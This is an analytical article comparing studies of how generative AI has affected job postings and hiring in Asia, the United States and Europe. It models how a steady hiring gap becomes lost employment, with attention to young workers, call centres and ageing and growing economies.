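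France Travail's website covers only part of the market, and AI-LERT uses only the vacancies that employers post there themselves. According to Le Fil IA, these were 32.6 percent of the site's offers in early 2026. If employers have been moving their office vacancies to private sites such as LinkedIn, the measured gap would grow even if hiring hadn't changed. But data on actual hires suggest that the decline is at least partly real. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily perform or assist with.

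Duthoit says the results don't isolate AI's contribution. AI-LERT found no significant relationship between AI exposure and job postings before ChatGPT, but its data start in 2021, so its record of that period is as short as that of a study that begins during the pandemic boom.

An earlier study by LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg, found instead that postings in exposed occupations had increased. *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026) used more than 75 million vacancies from France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg. Its data end in 2023, however, and AI-LERT detected the French gap only from the third quarter of that year. A hiring gap can also open while postings in exposed occupations are growing.

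### South Asia

The closest regional comparison with the IMF's study is the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*, which summarises research from October 2025. It uses a Lightcast database of 28 million job listings from 2020 to early 2025, the same Felten index as the IMF, and Pizzinelli and colleagues' complementarity score.

Postings for more exposed jobs fell substantially, but the decline came from jobs with low complementarity, such as software developers, call centre agents, accountants and proofreaders. Postings for exposed jobs with high complementarity, such as lawyers, teachers and architects, followed much the same path as those for less exposed jobs. Postings for call centre agents fell 24 percent relative to those for machine operators, but the World Bank picked these two occupations as an example, so the figure isn't a regional average comparable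 with the IMF's 10 percent.

The World Bank found that the decline began immediately after ChatGPT's release, whereas the IMF found little change until 2024. An immediate fall is hard to attribute to AI, since few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks. It could instead reflect a slump among India's software exporters, which would look like an effect of AI in the World Bank's estimates because the World Bank, unlike the IMF, didn't compare occupations within an industry.

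### The results side by side

| Place and source | Data end | Comparison | Gap | Latest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Asian economies (Lee) | April 2026 | More and less exposed occupations in the same industry | Nearly 10% | Flat |
| South Asia (World Bank) | Early 2025 | Call centre agents and machine operators | 24% | Not reported |
| United States (Liu and colleagues) | June 2025 | High and low substitution scores at similar exposure | 12% on average, 18% by year three | Widening |
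| United States (Liberty Street Economics) | 2025 | Exposure score of at least 0.2 and all others | No clear break after ChatGPT | Flat since 2023 |
| Texas, occupations (Smith) | Early 2025 | 10 points of exposure, same industry | About 8% | Wider than in 2023 |
| Texas, firms (Smith) | Early 2026 | More and less exposed firms | 8–9% | Wider than in mid-2024 |
| France (Gibson) | September 2026 | 10 points of exposure, same sector | 12.4% | Wider than in 2023 |
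| Germany (Gibson) | September 2026 | 10 points of exposure, same sector | 10.8% | Not reported |
| Sweden (Gibson) | September 2026 | 10 points of exposure, same sector | 10.2% | Not reported |

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues find that the spread of generative AI had no significant effect on job postings or layoffs in more exposed occupations.

### Why the sizes aren't comparable

Most of the gaps lie between 8 and 13 percent, but this agreement is partly a coincidence because the studies use different scales. Dodini and Smith's figures imply that the average job in their data scores only a little over 4 percent, so a difference of 10 percentage points is very large. The same difference is quite ordinary on Coface's scale, since Coface estimated in earlier work that AI puts 16 percent of the content of French jobs at risk, and 29 percent in engineering and computing occupations.

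If g is the gap for 10 points of exposure, and each extra point has the same proportional effect, the gap between two groups whose average scores differ by d points is

1 − (1 − g)^(d ÷ 10)

If the more and less exposed halves of the workforce differ by 6 points on the Texas scale and by 15 on the French one, the Texas gap of 8 percent becomes 5 percent and the French gap of 12.4 percent becomes 18 percent. Whether a gap is widening or narrowing is easier to compare across the studies than its size, because each study's scale stays the same from one quarter to the next.

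### Exposure or substitution

The choice of score could by itself make a continuing decline look flat. The World Bank classes about 70 percent of South Asia's exposed jobs as complementary to AI. If exposed postings divide in the same way, and postings for less exposed occupations don't change, the following could happen:

| Exposed postings | Before ChatGPT | After the first fall | A year later |
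|---|---|---|---|
| Easily replaced by AI | 300 | 200 | 180 |
| Complementary to AI | 700 | 700 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

A study that measures only exposure to AI finds a 10 percent gap that has stopped widening. Postings for jobs that AI can easily replace meanwhile fell by 33 percent and then by 40 percent. Growth in jobs that AI complements hides the second fall.

This explanation would reconcile the IMF's result with several of the others. Liu and colleagues measured substitution, and the scores for Texas and France measure how much of the work AI could automate. All of these studies found the gap kept growing after 2023. The New York Fed's result is the exception. Its score also gives more weight to automation, but the gap it found has been flat since 2023. The IMF could test the explanation by splitting its exposed occupations by complementarity.

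### Countries and the spread of AI

Business Today's *India's white collar workforce faces a different AI risk* (2026) reports a World Bank comparison for the first half of 2025, in which employers in high-income countries asked for AI skills over five times as often, relative to all their postings, as employers in middle-income countries did. This suggests that employers in high-income countries use AI more.

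Slower adoption would explain why the Asian gap opened later than the gaps in Texas and France, but not why it stopped widening. AI use was presumably still spreading in Asia, so if employers in poorer countries were only a year or two behind, the gap should have kept growing as they caught up.

In Texas, the gap between firms has grown about as fast as AI use. The share of firms using AI rose by about two-thirds in the two years to May 2026, and the gap rose by a little over half, from about 5.5 to 8.5 percent, between mid-2024 and early 2026. METR's time horizon for the leading models grew many times over in the same period. Two dates are far too few to establish a relationship, but the figures fit the view that hiring depends more on how many firms use AI than on how long a task it can complete.

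Differences between countries may also cancel out within the IMF's regional average, which would stay flat if the gap were still widening in Asia's richest economies while closing in others. Shu Yu of the World Bank and Xianguo Huang of AMRO used 555 million postings to test whether AI is displacing workers worldwide or only in high-income countries. Their data could show such a difference up to June 2025, but not in the year after.

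### The starting date

Studies that measure the gap from 2022 may be starting from an unusual peak in office hiring. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, found that vocational occupations' share of online vacancies in the EU fell from about 36 percent in 2019 to 33 percent in mid-2022, then returned to about 36 percent by early 2025. The share for all other occupations was therefore about three percentage points higher in mid-2022 than in 2019 or early 2025.

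Postings for these other occupations fell by 12 percent relative to vocational ones when measured from mid-2022, but didn't fall at all when measured from 2019. Cedefop thinks that AI may have contributed to the reversal, along with the recovery of construction and manufacturing after the pandemic. The figures show how a temporary boom can produce a gap of about the same size as the IMF's. They don't show that the IMF's gap is a return to normal, because vocational jobs aren't the same as jobs with low exposure to AI, and these shares include shifts between industries.

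This objection applies less to Liu and colleagues' result, because their postings data go back to 2018 and they found no significant difference in trends before ChatGPT's release.

### Which studies run late enough

The Asian gap probably reached its full size during 2025. If the IMF's data had ended in June of that year, as the World Bank's American data do, they might have shown a gap that was still widening. The American rise to 18 percent could therefore have levelled off soon afterwards. The South Asian data end even earlier, and LISER's data end before the Asian gap opened.

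The New York Fed's data cover the rest of 2025 but not 2026. The gap they show has levelled off, but this only weakly supports the IMF's account, because the gap began to open before ChatGPT was released and stopped widening at least a year before the Asian gap did.

Only the figures for Texas firms and AI-LERT extend into 2026. The Texas gap was clearly wider in early 2026 than in mid-2024, but most of the change may have come before the Asian gap levelled off. AI-LERT is better evidence of a continuing decline, because Duthoit reports that the slowdown has deepened and spread to new occupations. Even so, some of the widening in France could have happened after April 2026, when the IMF's data had ended and employers had access to better models.

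None of these studies shows a gap opening in 2024 and levelling off in 2025, so the IMF's result has no independent confirmation. The data recent enough to contradict it come from Texas and three European countries, and provide little evidence about Asia. The most useful addition would be the IMF's own estimates for May to September 2026, which would show whether the Asian gap was still near 10 percent in the quarter when the French gap was 12.4 percent.

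## How a steady hiring gap affects employment over time

If the hiring gap stays at 10 percent, employment in exposed occupations will still fall further behind for years. Employers who recruit less than before don't replace everyone who leaves, and the missing hires add up. Lee reports that the IMF expects the effects to build slowly, because postings reflect only new hiring.

### From fewer hires to fewer jobs

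If an occupation has 1,000 workers and 150 of them leave their jobs each year, its separation rate, the share of workers who leave in a year, is 15 percent. Employment stays at 1,000 as long as employers hire 150 people a year. If hiring drops by 10 percent to 135 and stays there, employment falls to 985 after one year. In the second year, about 148 people leave and employers again hire 135, so about 972 workers remain. The decline slows each year, and employment levels off at 900, because 15 percent of 900 is 135, the number of people hired each year.

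Write s for the separation rate and Lₜ for the shortfall in employment after t years. Each year, a share s of the old shortfall disappears, because people whom nobody hired can't leave, and the missing hires add 10% × s:

Lₜ₊₁ = (1 − s) × Lₜ + 10% × s

Starting from no shortfall, this gives

Lₜ = 10% × (1 − (1 − s)ᵗ)

| Separation rate | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time to reach half the final loss |
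|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 5.7% | 8.3 years |
| 15% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 5.6% | 8.0% | 4.3 years |
| 30% | 3.0% | 6.6% | 8.3% | 9.7% | 1.9 years |

Employment eventually falls by 10 percent in every row, and the separation rate affects only how quickly this happens. Employment would fall quickly at a call centre where a third of the staff leave every year, and very slowly at a government office where people stay for decades. The 15 percent rate is an illustration, not a measured figure for Asia.

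The table also starts with a full 10 percent gap, whereas the Asian gap opened gradually over 2024 and 2025. If it opened evenly, employment in exposed occupations would have been about 2 percent lower by April 2026 at a separation rate of 15 percent, and 1 percent lower at a rate of 8 percent. Losses that small are easy to miss in employment statistics. Even if the gap widened no further, the losses would reach about 6 and 4 percent, respectively, by the end of 2030.

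These are shortfalls compared with what employment would otherwise have been, so an occupation can keep growing while its shortfall increases. This is one reason rising employment in Southeast Asia's exposed occupations doesn't rule out a loss of jobs to AI.

### When the loss is smaller or larger

The formula treats a 10 percent gap in postings as a 10 percent gap in hires and the separation rate as constant. Both assumptions could easily be wrong.

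People tend to stay in their jobs when vacancies are scarce. If the separation rate in the example fell from 15 to 14 percent, 135 hires a year would be enough to keep 964 people employed, and the final loss would be 3.6 percent instead of 10. If the separation rate fell to 13.5 percent, there would be no loss.

Lower turnover could have caused the hiring gap. If office workers became more cautious about quitting, employers would have fewer posts to refill and would advertise less. A 10 percent gap could then open without employers eliminating any jobs. The IMF's comparison within industries removes this effect only if quits fell equally in more and less exposed occupations. Data on quits by occupation would show whether employers were eliminating posts or had fewer to fill.

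Layoffs work in the opposite direction. If the separation rate rose to 20 percent for a year, perhaps because employers used a recession to cut staff, employment would fall from 1,000 to 935 in that year.

Postings that never lead to a hire matter only if their share changes. Suppose 80 percent of postings for exposed occupations used to end in a hire. If that share has risen to 85 percent because employers stopped publishing some speculative advertisements, a 10 percent fall in postings means only 4.4 percent fewer hires. If it has dropped to 75 percent, the same fall in postings means nearly 16 percent fewer hires. Recruitment through referrals and internal transfers could also reduce the effect. If 40 percent of hires never involve an online posting and those hires hold steady, a 10 percent fall in the rest lowers total hires by 6 percent.

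### Why newcomers lose more than existing staff

Fewer vacancies hurt people who need a job, including graduates, parents returning to work and anyone who has just lost one.

The hiring gap's effect on people from outside the occupation depends on whom employers still hire. In the example, suppose that 70 of the 150 people who leave their jobs each year go to another employer in the same occupation, 50 change occupation, and 30 retire or stop working. Employers fill their 150 vacancies with those 70 experienced workers and 80 people from outside the occupation.

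| | Before | Experienced workers still move as often | Both groups lose 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers hired | 70 | 70 | 63 |
| People hired from outside | 80 | 65 | 72 |
| Total hires | 150 | 135 | 135 |
| Fall in outside hires | | 19% | 10% |
| Jobs lost in the first year | | 15 | 8 |

If postings have fallen by a tenth but experienced workers change employers as often as before, outsiders lose nearly a fifth of their openings. If both groups lose a tenth of their openings, employment declines much more slowly, at the pace in the 8 percent row of the earlier table. In that case, the rate at which people leave the occupation matters more than the rate at which they change employers.

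The hiring gap also leaves existing staff with fewer outside offers to bargain with, and those who lose their jobs compete for fewer vacancies. Employers that train too few beginners may later have too few experienced workers. Lee makes this argument about South Korea, warning that it could use up the next generation's skills in advance.

### What payroll records show

The best evidence of an age difference comes from the November 2025 version of the American payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms up to September 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell 16 percent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

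In the most exposed occupations, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 6 percent between late 2022 and September 2025, while the number of older workers grew by 6 to 9 percent. If the young group made up a tenth of the workforce at the start, total employment in these occupations still rose by roughly 5 to 7 percent, so the total alone would not show the decline among young workers.

A small overall loss of jobs can be a large one for young workers. If 100 of the 1,000 workers in the hiring example are aged 22 to 25, and all 15 hires missing in the first year would have come from that group, young employment falls by 15 percent while total employment falls by 1.5 percent. The 15 percent fall is close to the figure in the American payroll study, but this doesn't show that the same thing happened in Asia, because that study covers only the United States and measures jobs instead of postings.

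Brynjolfsson and colleagues also grouped occupations by how people use Anthropic's Claude models. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where AI mostly automates tasks, but grew where it most often supports the worker. Pay changed little, which suggests that employers hired fewer people rather than offering lower salaries. In occupations with few college graduates, employment in more and less AI-exposed jobs diverged for workers up to age 40, so age gave less protection there.

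The timing makes it hard to use this study to support the IMF's account. The American decline was sharpest from late 2022 and early 2023, while Asian hiring changed little until 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that factors other than generative AI may have contributed.

### Young and older workers in South Korea

South Korea has a similar age pattern. Lee cites a Bank of Korea analysis that found the number of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 211,000 between July 2022 and July 2025. Industries with high AI exposure accounted for 98.6 percent of the fall, or about 208,000 jobs. Over the same three years, people in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs.

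The two totals are almost equal, but they don't show that employers replaced young workers with older ones. The number of young Koreans is shrinking, so some of the fall would have happened without AI. The figures also group workers by industry instead of occupation, so a bank's security guards count as exposed even if AI can do very little of their work. July 2022 is an awkward starting point too, because it was before ChatGPT's release and close to the peak of the pandemic hiring boom.

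But population decline can't easily explain why nearly all the losses were in exposed industries. If it were the only cause, other industries should have lost many young workers too, unless the exposed ones already employed almost all of them. Lee notes that Korean experts disagree about the cause and the measurement. The Bank of Korea's figures are consistent with a hiring gap that mainly affects beginners, but they can't show how much of it AI caused.

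### The IMF's five-year estimate

In January 2026 Georgieva said that after five years, employment in occupations vulnerable to AI was 3.6 percent lower in regions with high demand for AI skills than in regions with less. That figure looks directly comparable with the calculation above. At a separation rate of 15 percent, a hiring gap of 6.5 percent would produce that loss in five years. At a separation rate of 8 percent, the gap would have to be 10.6 percent, very close to the one in Asia.

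The close match is probably a coincidence. The IMF compared regions, while the hiring gap is a difference between occupations. Any five-year results available in January 2026 must also start before ChatGPT's release, when employers asking for AI skills mostly wanted people to build machine-learning systems. The figure is useful mainly as a sign that losses of a few percent over five years are realistic.

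The lower employment in those regions is compatible with the IMF's view that demand for AI skills has steadied hiring in Asia if workers with AI skills take different jobs from the ones that disappear. Georgieva reports that employment in American regions rose overall as demand for new skills of all kinds grew. The gains went mostly to high-skill and low-skill workers, while routine office jobs came under pressure.

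### Call centres

Call centres should show the effect of weaker hiring early, because their staff turnover is high and chatbots can handle many customer questions. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026) put global call centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

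A fall of that size could have happened without mass layoffs. At a separation rate of 30 percent, call centres would only have had to hire about 8 percent fewer people than left.

The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, shows no such decline. Its contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association, cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, estimates that 21 to 28 percent of jobs are exposed to generative AI in the Southeast Asian countries with comparable data, and places the Philippines near the top because of this industry.

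The figures don't necessarily conflict. Companies in rich countries may have closed call centres at home and moved part of the work to Manila, which would reduce the global total while Philippine employment grew. The association also counts firms that do accounting, medical records and other office work, so some of its 60,000 new workers may not handle customer calls, and it has an interest in presenting the industry as healthy. Still, a growing workforce in such an exposed industry is good evidence that exposure alone doesn't determine what happens to jobs in a particular country.

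### Few workers move to less exposed occupations

A shortage of vacancies would do less harm if people could easily move into other work. Lee reports that about 5 percent of workers in the IMF's study change occupation in a year, and that the IMF found no visible movement towards occupations less exposed to AI.

At that rate, 50 of the 1,000 workers in the example change occupation each year, and the 15 missing hires equal almost a third of them. If everyone who missed out replaced another occupation changer, the pattern of moves would look quite different. But most of the people who missed out are probably new to the labour market. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and becomes a nurse hasn't changed occupation, because nursing is their first. The IMF's result is therefore better evidence that existing workers are staying in their occupations than that nobody is adjusting.

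Staying may be sensible for someone who still has a job. An accountant who retrains as an electrician gives up years of experience and may earn nothing during the training. Those who do move often remain in exposed work. Revelio Labs found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call-centre workers who moved on took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

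Lee considers this lack of movement more important than the 10 percent figure and argues that South Korea should focus less on adopting AI quickly and more on helping people change jobs. One proposal is to replace part of people's income while they move from more exposed to less exposed work. Georgieva also suggests affordable housing, since a vacancy in another city is of little use to somebody who can't afford to live there. Neither measure creates vacancies, so both would help most in countries where less exposed employers are short of staff.

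### Young economies need more hires

Growing economies depend on hiring more than stable ones do, because employers have to fill new posts as well as replace people who leave. If employment would otherwise grow by a share g each year, the shortfall becomes

Lₜ = 10% × (1 − ((1 − s) ÷ (1 + g))ᵗ)

With a separation rate of 15 percent, this gives the following results for an occupation that starts with 1,000 workers:

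| Growth in employment without the gap | Missing hires in the first year | Shortfall after 5 years | Actual change in employment over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3% a year | 18 | 6.2% | +8.8% |
| None | 15 | 5.6% | −5.6% |
| −1.2% a year | 14 | 5.3% | −10.8% |

The growing occupation has the largest shortfall even though its employment rises. That increase may not be very reassuring in a country where the number of people looking for work is rising faster.

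bangkokbiznews reports that developing Asia needs 150 million new jobs over the next ten years, while Lee gives the same number for the whole Asia-Pacific region. For the developing world as a whole, Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026) quotes Banga's projection that 1.2 billion young people will reach working age over the decade, with only 420 million new jobs for them. Not all of them will look for work, but the difference is enormous.

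The present hiring gap is a small part of this problem. Hennig and Khan estimated that about a quarter of jobs in Asia's emerging economies are exposed to AI. If a quarter of the 150 million new jobs were in exposed occupations and a tenth of those never appeared, the region would be 3.75 million jobs short, or 2.5 percent of what it needs. This calculation leaves out losses among existing jobs.

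The proportion could be higher, because the IMF expects the jobs India, Indonesia and the Philippines still need to create to be more exposed than their existing ones. Factories need fewer workers than they used to, so these countries are counting on office and service work to employ their graduates. If half of the new jobs were exposed, the shortfall would be 7.5 million. webindia123 also reports a concern that AI could make it harder for Indian workers to move from farms into more productive manufacturing and service jobs.

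Many graduates in these countries already can't find suitable work. According to Lee, the chapter reports that graduate unemployment is close to 30 percent in some emerging economies and that about 70 percent of Philippine graduates have jobs that don't require a degree. Losing more office vacancies might therefore barely change total employment, because people who can't afford to be unemployed take whatever work they can get. China Daily reports that the IMF warned AI could worsen underemployment over the long term.

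### Ageing economies have fewer workers to employ

China, Japan and South Korea have the opposite problem, because they could lose nearly 25 percent of their working population by 2050, according to an IMF book described in AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026). That is about 1.2 percent a year, or 5.8 percent over five years.

Hennig and Khan class about half of the jobs in Asia's advanced economies as exposed. If employment in those jobs were 5.6 percent lower after five years and other employers hired no more people than before, total employment would be 2.8 percent lower. The workforce would have shrunk by twice as much, so employers would on average find it harder to recruit than they do now.

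This helps explain why governments in East Asia are relatively relaxed about AI and jobs. According to a commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, policymakers there treat AI as an addition to a workforce they can't easily enlarge, partly because politics and law limit immigration.

AsiaOne reports that Georgieva expects AI to add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to annual growth in advanced Asia, and thinks this could more than offset the effect of ageing. Over the 24 years to 2050, the extra growth would make output 13 to 27 percent higher. But with 25 percent fewer workers, output per worker would have to rise by 33 percent just to keep total output the same. AI could make up the whole loss only if output fell by a smaller percentage than the workforce, which is plausible because each remaining worker would have more machines and buildings.

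National totals also hide a mismatch between vacancies and the people looking for work. An ageing country may need more nurses and builders while its young graduates are looking for office jobs, and South Korea's figures suggest that a country can lose jobs for young people even as its overall workforce shrinks. Lee reports that the IMF's optimism about ageing economies depends on their managing the short-term shock well. Srinivasan said in Bangkok that the outcome depends on whether AI supports workers or automates their jobs. He thinks advanced economies are more exposed but also better placed to benefit.
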